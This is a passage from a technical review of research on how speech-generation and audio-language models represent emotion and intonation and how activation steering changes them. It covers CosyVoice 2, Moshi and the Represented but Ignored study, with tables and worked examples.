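The layer has 10 million parameters, while full fine-tuning changes 311 million. The emotion2vec classifier detected the intended emotion in 69.7% of the original model's clips. Full fine-tuning left that figure unchanged, and the new layer raised it to 74.3%. Tripling the steering strength raised it to 75.9%, but the word error rate rose from 7.9% to 11.6% and accuracy for happiness fell back to its original level. At four times the strength, overall accuracy dropped below that of the unsteered model.

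Ten listeners rated the emotional expression of the model with the new layer 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the original model and 3.79 for the fully fine-tuned model. In direct comparisons, they preferred the model with the layer to the original about 81% of the time. The same ten speakers appear in the training and test recordings, so the experiment tests new sentences but not new voices.

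Du and colleagues found that adding a constant vector after the last layer in IndexTTS2 hardly changed the pitch. *EmoShift* makes its change at a similar point, so a late intervention can evidently work if it adapts to the model's state, though the two studies used different models and measures.

### Giving each stage a different recording

Before steering CosyVoice 2 in *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave an emotional recording to one stage and a neutral recording to the other. Using 300 samples, they compared neutral and four emotional versions of each sentence, keeping the speaker and words the same.

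| Measure across the five versions | Emotion given to the language model | Emotion given to the renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pitch contours | 0.109 | 0.305 |
| Agreement between loudness contours | 0.308 | 0.737 |
| Spread of speaking rates | 0.691 | 0.518 |

Agreement is 1 when two contours are identical, so a lower value means the emotions sound more different. On every measure, changing the language model's recording made more difference than changing the renderer's. *CoCoEmo* concludes that the language model is the main source of emotional prosody and that the renderer mostly fills in the acoustics.

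In the last row, speaking rates varied a lot when only the renderer's recording changed, even though the renderer can't change duration. Some of that variation must have another source, perhaps a fresh random sample of speech tokens for each version. The same variation would also lower the agreement between contours. *CoCoEmo* doesn't report how much two neutral versions differ, so the renderer's contribution is unclear.

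The conclusion is also better supported for loudness than for pitch, where agreement was low in both conditions. The agreement measure falls if one voice is higher overall, even when the pitch contour is the same, so a renderer that only raised the whole voice would appear to have changed the contour.

### How the two stages represent emotion

Wang and colleagues built on this work by directly comparing internal states. They trained linear probes on 11,311 recordings, then tested them on 4,850 more from the same speakers and 4,530 from new speakers.

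| | Language model | Renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, familiar speakers | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Best accuracy, new speakers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Average drop across all layers | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | about 28 | about 13 |
| Change when emotions are pooled | +0.84 | −1.48 |

The renderer's states hold more emotional information about familiar speakers, but much of it doesn't carry over to new ones. A probe may be learning how one person sounds when angry instead of what anger sounds like in general. Wang and colleagues call this entanglement of speaker and emotion. Probe accuracy peaked in layers 10 to 17 of the language model but was about the same in every layer and at every refinement step of the renderer.

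Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how many independent ways the states can vary around a given point. Suppose we count the states within some distance of one recording's state, then double the distance. If the states lie along a line, the count doubles. If they lie on a flat sheet, it grows fourfold, and if they fill a solid, eightfold. The dimensionality $d$ is the exponent in

$$\text{number of neighbours} \propto r^{\,d}$$

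where $r$ is the distance. Wang and colleagues estimated it from each state's 50 nearest neighbours, once for each emotion separately and once for all emotions together. The last row of the table is the difference:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{all emotions}} - \text{average of } d_{\text{one emotion}}$$

In the language model, this difference was positive from layer 6 onwards. Wang and colleagues think this means that each emotion adds its own directions, which should make emotions easier to combine. In the renderer, the difference was negative in all 56 layers and at all ten steps, which they take as a sign that the emotions share one surface.

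The opposite signs agree with the probes but are weaker evidence. An increase of 0.84 is only about 3% of 28. The measure also depends entirely on near neighbours, so if the emotions formed well-separated clusters, nearly all of a state's neighbours would have the same emotion and pooling might barely change the estimate. Wang and colleagues also describe the language model's emotion space as low-dimensional, but its estimated dimension is twice the renderer's.

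### Steering towards a mixture of emotions

Both teams used mixed emotions to test how precisely each stage can control the voice. Suppose two of three people who rate a recording hear happiness and the third hears sadness. The target is then two-thirds happy and one-third sad, and the steering vector is the weighted sum

$$v_{\text{mix}} = \sum_e p_e v_e = \tfrac{2}{3}\,v_{\text{happy}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,v_{\text{sad}}$$

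A real vector has hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let $v_{\text{happy}} = (3, 3)$ and $v_{\text{sad}} = (-3, 0)$. A mixture of two-thirds happy and one-third sad is $(2, 2) + (-1, 0) = (1, 2)$. The first numbers have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the mixed vector is shorter than either original. If the model's state is $(30, 40)$ and the strength is 5, steering moves it to $(35, 50)$. Scaling that back to the original length of 50 gives about $(28.7, 41.0)$. The same mixed vector is applied throughout the sentence, so the voice doesn't switch between happy and sad.

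Wang and colleagues applied such mixtures to the language model at layers 14 and 17, to the renderer with the *EmoSteer-TTS* method, and to both together. They tested on CREMA-D, which had also supplied recordings for the steering vectors, and on IEMOCAP, which had not.

| Recordings | Stage steered (strength) | Probability of target emotions | Agreement with raters' ranking | Speaker similarity |
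|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | None | 0.065 | – | 0.871 |
| CREMA-D | Language model (5) | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 |
| CREMA-D | Renderer (2) | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| CREMA-D | Both (2) | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.808 |
| IEMOCAP | None | 0.197 | – | 0.888 |
| IEMOCAP | Language model (5) | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| IEMOCAP | Renderer (2) | 0.272 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
| IEMOCAP | Both (2) | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.845 |

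The ranking score measures how well the order in which steering raised emotion2vec's probabilities matches the order implied by the raters' votes. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Steering the language model gave the best scores in this table and left the speaker's voice almost unchanged. Steering the renderer gave slightly stronger emotion but made the voice less like the reference speaker.

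The loss of speaker similarity is better supported than the difference in ranking scores. A ranking score of about 0.2 is low for any method, and the gap between the stages depends on the chosen strength. At a renderer strength of 1.5, *CoCoEmo* also reports a score of 0.216 on IEMOCAP, level with the language model's. Listeners in *CoCoEmo* rated only how natural the speech was, and in neither study did they report which emotions they heard.

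Steering both stages produced the highest target probabilities in the table but did not give better control. Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons. The renderer's vectors came from unsteered runs, so they may not suit tokens from a steered language model. Changing the renderer also disturbs the speaker's voice. Finally, noise may accumulate when the two stages are adjusted independently.

Still, the evidence for interference is mixed. Adding language-model steering to renderer steering of the same strength lowered the ranking score from 0.193 to 0.176 on CREMA-D but raised it from 0.117 to 0.170 on IEMOCAP. At a joint strength of 1.5, *CoCoEmo* reports a score of 0.246 on IEMOCAP, better than steering either stage alone, though at 2.5 the word error rate reached 20.9%. The experiments used the same strength for both stages, although language-model steering alone worked best at 5. The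 two might work better together if their strengths were tuned separately.

### Is emotion always tied to the speaker in a renderer?

CosyVoice 2's design may explain the entanglement. Its developers removed the speaker vector from the language model because the vector also carried information about language and manner of speaking, which harmed the prosody. The renderer still has to reproduce the speaker's voice, so changing its states can easily change the voice.

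Zhang, Cao and Wu (2026), in *DUET*, report a seemingly opposite result. They probed F5-TTS and other models that generate spectrograms by diffusion or flow matching, and found that the directions for emotion and speaker were nearly perpendicular. In F5-TTS, the cosine between them was 0.029, where 0 means exactly perpendicular.

However, two random directions would give a similar figure. In $n$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine between random directions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.025 for the 1,024 dimensions of F5-TTS. The result rules out a large overlap between the average directions for emotion and speaker, but it doesn't show that anger is represented the same way for every speaker, which Wang and colleagues tested on new speakers. F5-TTS also has no separate language model, so its network may have to hold the more general representation of emotion that CosyVoice 2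 keeps in its language model.

*DUET* evaluated its steering with two emotion recognisers that the method itself did not use. When Zhang and colleagues steered only the internal states of F5-TTS, the recognisers identified the intended emotion in 45.4% of clips. This rose to 64.9% when they also adjusted the spectrogram at each step using feedback from emotion2vec, though anger reached only 40.9%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because anger depends on abrupt changes, while steering applies the same push throughout. It would be difficult to make only "1869" sound doubtful in an otherwise firm sentence for the same reason.

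### Which stage normally sets the prosody

Steering either stage changes the emotion that classifiers detect and, in some tests, the emotion that listeners hear, so steering alone can't show where the model normally sets its tone. Probing can't show this either. *CoCoEmo* found that emotion was easy to read in the early layers of IndexTTS2, but that steering those layers had little effect, apparently because the emotion input kept overriding the change.

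With a neutral reference clip and no steering, CosyVoice 2 gave the target emotion an average probability of 0.394 when the words suggested a similar emotion and 0.197 when they conflicted with it. The two groups used different sentences, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that CosyVoice 2 takes some of its style from the wording. Only its language model receives the words, so any style taken from them has to begin there. Any uncertainty the model might have about a date in the text would also have to begin there.

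In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) studied two other models, CSM and Fish Audio S2, and traced a speaking style that came from the text. As in Moshi, a large language model picks the first code of each frame, and a smaller network fills in the rest from the large model's hidden state. With each model, they generated speech for 90 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they ended with a full stop or a question mark. The question mark usually made the pitch rise on the last word.

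They then gave the smaller network the hidden states from the other version of the sentence. The pitch moved 98% of the way to the other version in CSM and 91% in S2. Swapping only the first codes moved it 1% in CSM and 11% in S2. The smaller network therefore produces the pitch contour, but it follows a pattern the large model has already set. *CoCoEmo* proposes a similar division between the two models, but here the information travels in the hidden states and hardly at all in the first codes.

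A voice can sound unsure by rising in pitch, as in "1869?", but eighteen style tags, including "[very uncertain]", left S2's pitch indistinguishable from its ordinary delivery. Vigneaux and Cole moved the pitch about three-quarters of the way from a statement's to a question's by adding the average difference between the hidden states of questions and statements. A probe separated the same states well, but steering along its direction moved the pitch only 5% of the way in CSM and 14% in S2. They measured pitch and voice quality by machine and ran no listening test.

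The division between language model and renderer in CosyVoice 2 may not last in its successors. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sums up the original design as "plan compactly, render continuously". In the newer Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the renderer receives the language model's continuous hidden states instead of its speech tokens, and part of the training also uses the renderer's errors to adjust the language model. Developers still reward the language model for good prosody in a separate stage of training. But the renderer can now receive information that no speech token holds, so it could produce subtle differences in tone even when the tokens are the same.

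## Steering emotion in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at once

The steering experiments described so far used text-to-speech models, but Moshi generates its own words while it listens. In October 2026 Kuli, an independent researcher, published what seems to be the first attempt to control emotion in such a model by editing its internal states. The emotions came from recordings, so the style was still imposed from outside the model. But the state that was edited is also the one Moshi uses to generate its words.

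### How Moshi produces a frame of sound

Moshi's main transformer has 32 layers, seven billion parameters and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Défossez and colleagues first trained it on text alone, under the name Helium, so most of its factual knowledge, for example about the Suez Canal, probably comes from that stage. In each 80-millisecond frame, Moshi takes in 17 tokens, one for its own words, eight for its own audio and eight for the user's audio. It looks up a vector for each token, and the sum of these vectors enters the first layer. The last layer produces $z_s$, the vector from which Moshi generates both text and audio.

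The text stream, or inner monologue, affects timing as well as wording. About 65% of its tokens are padding, because speech has fewer text tokens than frames. A special token marks the end of each run of padding, just before the next word. The length of the run determines when the next word starts, but not whether silence or a drawn-out vowel fills the time. Forcing the end-of-padding token makes Moshi start talking immediately.

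Helium's vocabulary splits numbers into single digits. If the year appears as digits in the inner monologue, 1869 and 1859 differ only at the third token. That token comes 160 milliseconds after the first, when the audio is probably still partway through "eighteen". Any pause before the year would therefore have to come from frames generated before Moshi had selected 1869 or 1859.

The smaller network that generates the eight codes for Moshi's voice has six layers. The last seven codes, which carry most of the pitch, run one frame behind the first because Défossez and colleagues found that a short delay made the speech more stable. In training, they weighted errors in the first code, which mostly specifies the speech sound, 100 times as heavily as errors in any other code. Training therefore pushed Moshi much harder towards the right speech sounds than towards the right intonation. The codec,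 Mimi, turns the codes directly into audio, without a flow-matching renderer that could add expression from a reference clip.

### Building the directions and adding them

To get a direction for anger, Kuli had Moshi process angry recordings from ESD as if they were its own speech. Kuli encoded the recordings with Mimi, wrote those codes into Moshi's output in place of the ones the smaller network would have generated, forced the transcript through the inner monologue, and kept the user's side silent. Kuli then averaged the residual stream over the last few frames of 800 clips per emotion and subtracted the average for neutral clips. The resulting direction describes Moshi's state just after it has spoken angrily, which may differ from its state just before it does so.

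The vector enters at layers 0, 8 and 24, at every frame from the start of speech:

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha \left(1 - \tfrac{l}{31}\right) r_l\, \hat v_l, \qquad \alpha = 0.30$$

Here $\hat v_l$ is the direction for layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $r_l$ is the median length of the state at that layer. The added vector is 30% as long as the state usually is at layer 0, 22% at layer 8 and 7% at layer 24. Kuli chose this strength and these layers in preliminary tests on other sentences.

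All three layers come before $z_s$, where Moshi's text and audio separate, so the same vector can change both the words and the sound. To limit its effect to the delivery, Kuli fixed the words by forcing 720 Harvard sentences through the inner monologue. The Harvard sentences are a standard set for testing speech quality, with a balanced mix of speech sounds and no emotional content. In a second setting, Moshi heard an emotional recording and answered in its own words.

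### Reading an emotion and producing it

Probes could detect a clip's emotion from Moshi's residual stream at every layer. With five categories, accuracy was 47.0% at layer 0 and peaked at 60.7% at layer 10, compared with 20% for guessing. Sadness and surprise were the easiest pair to separate, at 96.7%, and anger and happiness the hardest, at 76.7%. With only anger, happiness and surprise to choose from, the best layer reached 68.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Picking the best of 32 layers inflates these numbers a little, but layers 8 and 24, where the steering vectors are added, reached 66.1% and 67.8% on the same three-way choice.

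So Moshi's states do distinguish these three emotions. Steering mostly failed to. The table gives emotion2vec+ probabilities for the intended emotion, with the share of the score that real speech receives:

| Emotion added | Real speech | Steered, text forced | Share of real score | Strongest rival emotion | Share in free dialogue | Words misread, text forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.448 | 0.650 | 145% | Happy, 0.037 | 70% | 51.4% |
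| Happy | 0.633 | 0.481 | 76% | Surprise, 0.276 | 52% | 61.8% |
| Surprise | 0.458 | 0.136 | 30% | Happy, 0.463 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Angry | 0.717 | 0.177 | 25% | Happy, 0.328 | 26% | 32.2% |

When Kuli tried to make Moshi sound angry or surprised, the classifier detected more happiness than the intended emotion. This was already true in the first 1.2 seconds of the clips, so the voice didn't start out with the intended emotion and then drift toward happiness.

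The 145% for sadness doesn't mean that Moshi sounded sadder than people do, because Kuli applied the 1.5-second minimum for voiced sound to the generated clips but not to the real recordings used for the percentages. In another set of real recordings, the sad clips that met the minimum scored 0.720. Measured against those recordings, steered sadness is still the clear success at 90% of the real speech score, while happiness reaches 73%, surprise 23% and anger 22%.

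Kuli also injected four random vectors of the same size. With these, the average probability of "neutral" stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.60 without steering and 0.01 to 0.13 with the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors' effect therefore depends on their direction, not just their size. But this test is easy to pass, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the model represents. A vector for the difference between two speakers, for instance, would have been a harder test.

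The misread words are a bigger problem. Kuli used a version of Moshi compressed to 8-bit numbers, which fits on a laptop's graphics card. Even without steering, a speech recogniser misread 24.3% of the model's words, and with the vector for surprise it misread 71.5%. We don't know how well an emotion classifier works on speech that garbled, and Kuli ran no listening test. The full-precision model might also represent emotion differently.

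In free dialogue, the results for anger and surprise were nearly the same, but sadness fell to 70% and happiness to 52%. Moshi's replies were so short that only 72 to 105 of the 250 clips in each condition had enough voiced sound to score. The vector could also change what Moshi said, so the lower scores may reflect the words, the small samples or a weaker effect on the voice.

### What anger, happiness and surprise have in common

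A small example shows how a probe can tell two emotions apart while the steering vectors for them do almost the same thing. Suppose that a state has only two numbers. The first measures how energetic the voice is, and the second is positive for anger and negative for happiness. Neutral clips average $(0, 0)$, angry ones $(7, 3)$ and happy ones $(7, -3)$. A probe can look at the second number alone and separate the emotions easily. But each steering vector is the difference from neutral, so both vectors consist mostly of energy. The cosine between them is

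$$\frac{7 \cdot 7 - 3 \cdot 3}{7^2 + 3^2} = \frac{40}{58} \approx 0.69$$

which is also the cosine that Kuli measured between the real vectors for anger and happiness at layer 24.

Some of that similarity comes from the speakers, because the same ten people recorded every emotion. Kuli therefore built each emotion's direction twice, once from each half of the speakers, and compared directions across the halves. Anger and happiness matched surprise almost as well as they matched themselves. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness matched itself far better than it matched any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58.

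Kuli concludes that the effect of steering depends on this geometry, not on the vector's label. That explains why sadness worked and the other three emotions blurred together, but not which emotion the resulting speech expressed. Anger's nearest neighbour was surprise, yet the angry vector produced speech that scored 0.328 for happiness and only 0.084 for surprise. Moshi's ordinary voice may be part of the reason. Without steering, it already scored 0.163 for happiness and 0.004 for surprise, so a general push towards more energy might make a fairly cheerful voice more cheerful.

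If a shared component causes the confusion, removing it should help. Kuli found the direction $s$ that best summarised all four emotion vectors at each layer, and subtracted part of each vector's component along it:

$$v(\beta) = v - (1 - \beta)\,(v \cdot s)\,s$$

At $\beta = 1$ the vector is unchanged, and at $\beta = 0$ the shared component is gone. Kuli then rescaled the result to its usual length, so the part that distinguishes the emotions grows as the shared part shrinks. In the two-number example, halving the energy turns the angry vector from $(7, 3)$ into $(3.5, 3)$, raising the distinguishing part from 39% to 65% of the vector's length.

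| Emotion added | Full vector | Half the shared part removed | All of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |

Each setting used 240 sentences, so the first column differs slightly from the earlier results. For anger, removing half of the shared part cut the happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162, and the classifier rated the voice as more angry than happy for the first time. The share of misread words also fell, from 32.2% to 22.6%, slightly below the figure for unsteered speech. Surprise got worse at every step. Sadness barely changed, as expected, because its vector was not closely aligned with the shared direction.

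Removing the whole component that anger shares with happiness and surprise left almost no anger, so that component is part of what makes a voice sound angry. In IndexTTS2, anger and happiness also both raised the pitch by roughly three semitones.

Kuli suggests that vectors designed to separate emotions, like a probe's, might steer better than averages, but two results give reason for caution. Once the part it shared with other emotions was removed, Kuli's angry vector contained little except what sets anger apart, and it hardly worked. Similarly, Vigneaux and Cole found that a probe's direction separated questions from statements well but barely changed the pitch.

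### How much of the anger the codec loses

Moshi's codec, Mimi, limits how angry any steering vector can make the model sound. To estimate that limit, Kuli compared 100 recordings per emotion with the audio produced when the recordings' Mimi codes replaced Moshi's output. Since none of Moshi's own codes were used in that audio, any loss of emotion should come from the codec.

| Emotion | Recording | Re-rendered | Share kept | Steered speech as share of re-rendered |
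|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.663 | 0.563 | 85% | 85% |
| Surprise | 0.593 | 0.459 | 77% | 30% |
| Sad | 0.720 | 0.470 | 65% | 138% |
| Angry | 0.791 | 0.315 | 40% | 56% |

Anger lost the most, and the classifier rated much of what was left as neutral. Mimi reproduces the shape of a pitch contour well, so the loss may involve loudness, pitch range or a harsh voice quality, which a measure of contour shape doesn't capture.

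Both the codec and the steering vector contribute to the shortfall for anger, but their shares depend on the calculation. Real speech scored 0.717, the re-rendered recordings 0.315, and steered speech 0.177. By subtraction, the codec accounts for 0.402 of the 0.540 gap, or about three-quarters. In ratios, the codec reduces the score to 44% of the original, and steering reaches 56% of what remains, which is closer to Kuli's own estimate that the codec causes about half of the shortfall. Most of the vector's part can be recovered, since removing half the shared direction raised the anger score to 0.288, or 91% of the re-rendered score. For surprise, the codec explains very little of the shortfall, which comes mainly from the steering vector.

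The re-rendered score measures how well Mimi copies those particular recordings, so it is not a strict upper limit. Steered speech exceeded it for sadness, and other sequences of codes might decode to angrier speech.

Kuli also let Moshi continue on its own after each recording ended. The style of these continuations is closer to one the model selects itself, since nothing forces it to stay angry. But about 85% of them had too little voiced sound to score, which left 14 to 16 clips per emotion. Anger averaged 0.073 in those clips and sadness 0.314. There are too few clips to tell whether Moshi maintains an emotion it has started speaking with.

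### Steering Moshi's readiness to listen

The same subtraction method worked better for a different property. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user interrupts Moshi or two other full-duplex models, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat. At each frame, they translated the states of intermediate layers into token probabilities and checked whether these favoured the user's next sound or the model's own output. PersonaPlex's states tracked its own speech while it spoke, and often predicted the user's next word while it listened. After an abrupt interruption, the switch to listening took seven or eight frames, or about 0.6 seconds, a delay the paper calls state inertia.

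To measure the harm, they interrupted the models with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" A model that misses "submarine" lacks the information to answer. They then subtracted the average speaking state from the average listening state and added the resulting vector at layer 23 of Moshi, at decreasing strength over the first three frames of the interruption.

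| Moshi's responses | No interruption | Interrupted | Interrupted, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the first word | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Correct | 43% | 22% | 34% |

Adding a vector can thus change Moshi's behaviour a great deal without retraining. This task was easier than steering emotion because it involved only one contrast, with no similar third state for the model to shift into, and because the vector was applied for only a quarter of a second. Chang and colleagues tested what the models understood, not how they sounded, so the result doesn't bear directly on tone.

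### Models trained to take instructions

Most controllable full-duplex models were trained to follow instructions, few of which concern emotion. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, adapts Moshi so that a written prompt sets its role and a short recording sets its voice. Before the conversation starts, the text prompt goes into the inner monologue and the recording goes into the stream for Moshi's own audio. Similarity to the requested speaker rose from 0.10 in the original Moshi to 0.57. The model might also copy the recording's emotion, but Roy and colleagues measured only the speaker's identity.

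*SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) trained PersonaPlex to accept new instructions during a conversation. A second language model follows the dialogue and inserts each instruction into PersonaPlex's inner monologue between two special markers, without advancing conversation time. The instructions set goals, such as "Ask for a latte", and leave the tone to PersonaPlex.

*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model built on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, with a different codec and about 2,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. Its prompt sets the voice, the topic, who speaks first, and how often the model should interrupt or make listening noises such as "mm-hm". The number of listening noises correlated with the number requested at 0.54, and the number of interruptions at 0.25. The model produced fewer of both than requested. It has no control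 for emotion.

The closest counterpart to Kuli's experiment that uses training is *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and the University of Maryland. It fine-tuned Moshi on about 8,500 hours of audio, partly natural conversation and partly examples of requested delivery, without changing the model's architecture or codec. In tests with 390 spoken requests about tone, persona, accent or style, and speed or length, the new model met every criterion for delivery in 65.1% of the applicable cases, compared with 20.6% for Moshi and 16.4% for PersonaPlex. Mimi's codes therefore allow much more control over delivery than the released Moshi shows, even though Moshi's original training included requests for particular voices.

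These figures can't be compared directly with Kuli's, because they cover far more than emotion and have no separate score for anger. An AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged the speech against reference clips. Tyagi and colleagues also averaged only their three best runs, which may have inflated the score. Between 32% and 51% of responses passed when the words had to meet the criteria too.

They then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's timing, directly rewarding only its choices in the inner monologue, including the padding tokens, and not the audio codes. In a synthetic test, the share of users' pauses during which the model started to speak fell from 26.5% to 9%. Part of the change may have come through the main transformer's effect on the audio, but it fits the role of padding in Moshi's design, where the model chooses between waiting and speaking before it produces any sound.

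## Models that register a speaker's tone but do not act on it

Moshi's internal states distinguished some emotions that Kuli's steering mostly failed to produce in Moshi's voice. Research on how models take in speech has found a related gap, where a model can hold clear information about how a person sounded and still answer almost as if it had read a transcript. Likewise, in the case of the doubtful "1869", finding uncertainty about the date inside a voice assistant wouldn't show that the uncertainty affects the assistant's voice.

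These studies examine the tone of the person in the recording, not a tone imposed on the model's output or chosen by the model. The most complete account is *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), which tested the text answers of Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

### Three ways to get a tone wrong

Suppose someone says "You remembered the lilies" with rising pitch, as a question, and a model labels it a statement. Peng and Nuchged distinguish three failures that would all produce this answer:

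- The tone is not perceived. The audio encoder, or the projector that converts its output for the language model, loses the rise in pitch.
- The tone is misinterpreted. The rise gets through, but the language model's internal state represents a statement.
- The tone is represented but underused. The internal state represents a question, and the model answers "statement" anyway.

The intonation test used 430 recordings from the IViE collection, in which 72 people read three pairs of sentences as statements and questions. The emotion tests used 4,348 clips from CREMA-D and 10,073 from VESUS, in which actors read the same lines in angry, happy, sad and neutral voices. DeSTA2.5 was not tested on CREMA-D because it had been trained on those recordings, leaving eleven combinations of model and collection.

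Linear probes trained on the projector's output tested the models' perception of tone. In the three models with encoders derived from the speech recogniser Whisper, the probes identified emotion correctly 69% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They distinguished questions from statements by intonation 71% to 81% of the time. Phi-4, which has a different encoder, reached 79% on intonation but did no better on emotion than an untrained encoder.

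The test for interpretation multiplies the model's state, at the position where it is about to answer, by the model's own output matrix, $W$. This gives scores for words such as "question" and "statement" before the last layer has finished. The AUC summarises these scores as the chance that a random question scores higher than a random statement. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and the threshold for a clear representation was 0.75. Eight of the eleven combinations passed, with values from 0.81 to 1.00. The evidence for intonation is weaker than it appears from the AUC, because outside DeSTA2.5 a linear classifier could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 of the one bit needed to tell questions from statements.

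### How much the voice changes the answer

A model may label a sentence correctly because of its words. Peng and Nuchged therefore gave each model the same sentence in three forms: a transcript alone (the baseline), the audio, and a transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)" (the reference). They scored recall, the share of real questions that the model labelled as questions, or the average of that share across the four emotions. The recovery is

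$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

In a supplementary test on ESD, Audio-Flamingo-3 had a recall of 0.207 from the transcript, 0.680 from the audio and 0.991 with the written cue. The recovery is $(0.680 - 0.207)/(0.991 - 0.207) = 0.473/0.784$, or 60%, meaning that the audio raised recall 60% as much as stating the emotion in writing did.

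| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30%, underused | 92%, close to reference | 43%, underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | Excluded | 59%, underused |

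Seven of the eleven combinations show underuse. The four exceptions are Phi-4 on both emotion collections, where its encoder had lost the emotion; Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, where the internal representation was weak; and Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, where it used nearly all it could.

In the most extreme case, a linear classifier could perfectly separate DeSTA2.5's late states for questions and statements, but the model answered "statement" to every clip unless the cue was in writing. Two of the three sentence pairs have identical words. In the third, the pronoun also changes ("We live in Ealing", "You live in Ealing?"), which would help a classifier on a third of the clips.

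The recovery figures probably overstate how much emotional information goes unused, because the written cue nearly states the answer while a recording can be ambiguous. On VESUS, a probe on Audio-Flamingo-3's projector output classified 69% of clips from unfamiliar actors correctly, compared with 57% for the model's own answers. Emotion seems easier to read in the model's later layers, so the real gap may exceed 12 points, but the 43% recovery figure makes it look much larger.

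### Changing the state to change the answer

A model's internal state could encode tone without influencing its answer. To test this, Peng and Nuchged steered the models at the answer position, in the layer where the tone was easiest to read. They added $\alpha$ times the average difference in activations between questions and statements, and did the same for happy against sad and angry against neutral. In all eighteen cases, increasing $\alpha$ made the intended answer more likely, with slopes from 0.29 to 3.20 in log-odds per unit of $\alpha$. For Qwen2.5-Omni on intonation, the slope was 1.34, so each unit of $\alpha$ multiplied the odds of "question" by about $e^{1.34} \approx 3.8$.

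In activation patching, copying a state from a happy recording into a run on a sad one made "happy" more likely, and the reverse copy made "sad" more likely. The same pattern held for every model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4, the same copy at layer 1 had almost no effect, so the effect doesn't come merely from swapping states.

With a large enough $\alpha$, recall reached 100% in fifteen of the eighteen cases. Qwen2.5-Omni, for instance, went from labelling 37% of angry CREMA-D clips as angry to labelling all of them as angry. But shifting a model's answers towards one class is a weaker result than making them accurate. Suppose a model labels a clip as a question whenever its score is above zero, and that two questions score −1 and −2 while two statements score −4 and −5. The model labels all four clips as statements. Adding 3 to every score gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, and all four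 labels are correct. Adding 6 gives 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the model labels all four clips as questions. Recall for questions is 100% in both cases, so recall alone can't distinguish an accurate model from one with the opposite bias.

Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that, at the strengths needed for full recall, the model's answers also changed for some clips of the other class. Even at the best strength, adding the same amount to every score only moves the threshold, so it can't help when a statement already scores higher than a question.

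DeSTA2.5 again stands out. Adding the average difference never changed its answer from "statement", even at $\alpha = 8$, but copying in the state from a real question raised the log-odds of "question" by 7.15, about 25 times the effect of one unit of the average difference. Peng and Nuchged attribute the failure to the shallow slope, but don't explain why it is so shallow when copying in a real state has such a large effect. Du and colleagues saw a similar contrast in IndexTTS2, where patching changed the pitch far more than steering did.

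A sparse edit did change DeSTA2.5's answer. Peng and Nuchged trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and, like Du and colleagues, used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer. Between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of those available, accounted for 95% of the total estimated contribution. Shifting only these features brought recall to at least 99% in seventeen of the eighteen cases and to 78% in the other. This edit also shifts the answer in only one direction, so the same objection applies. For emotion, some of the features correlated strongly with loudness, by up to 0.73 in absolute value. For intonation, the correlation with pitch slope was only about 0.3.

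### What gets through the encoder, and what fades later

A study from November 2026 measured more precisely what an encoder keeps, for one practical use of prosody. A voice assistant has to judge whether a user has finished speaking or only paused, and developers have long given it hand-built measures of pitch, loudness and timing to help. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, asked whether those measures still help a system that already has a speech-recognition encoder. They trained a detector on the encoder's features $R$, trained it again with 41 prosodic measures $P$ added, and calculated the gain:

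$$\Delta = \text{CE}(y \mid R) - \text{CE}(y \mid R, P)$$

CE is the average number of bits per frame needed to encode the correct labels $y$ using the detector's predictions, so better predictions lower it. Prosody reduced CE by 0.053 bits on the raw spectral input, by 0.021 after the first of the encoder's six stacks of layers, and by 0.018 at the final layer.

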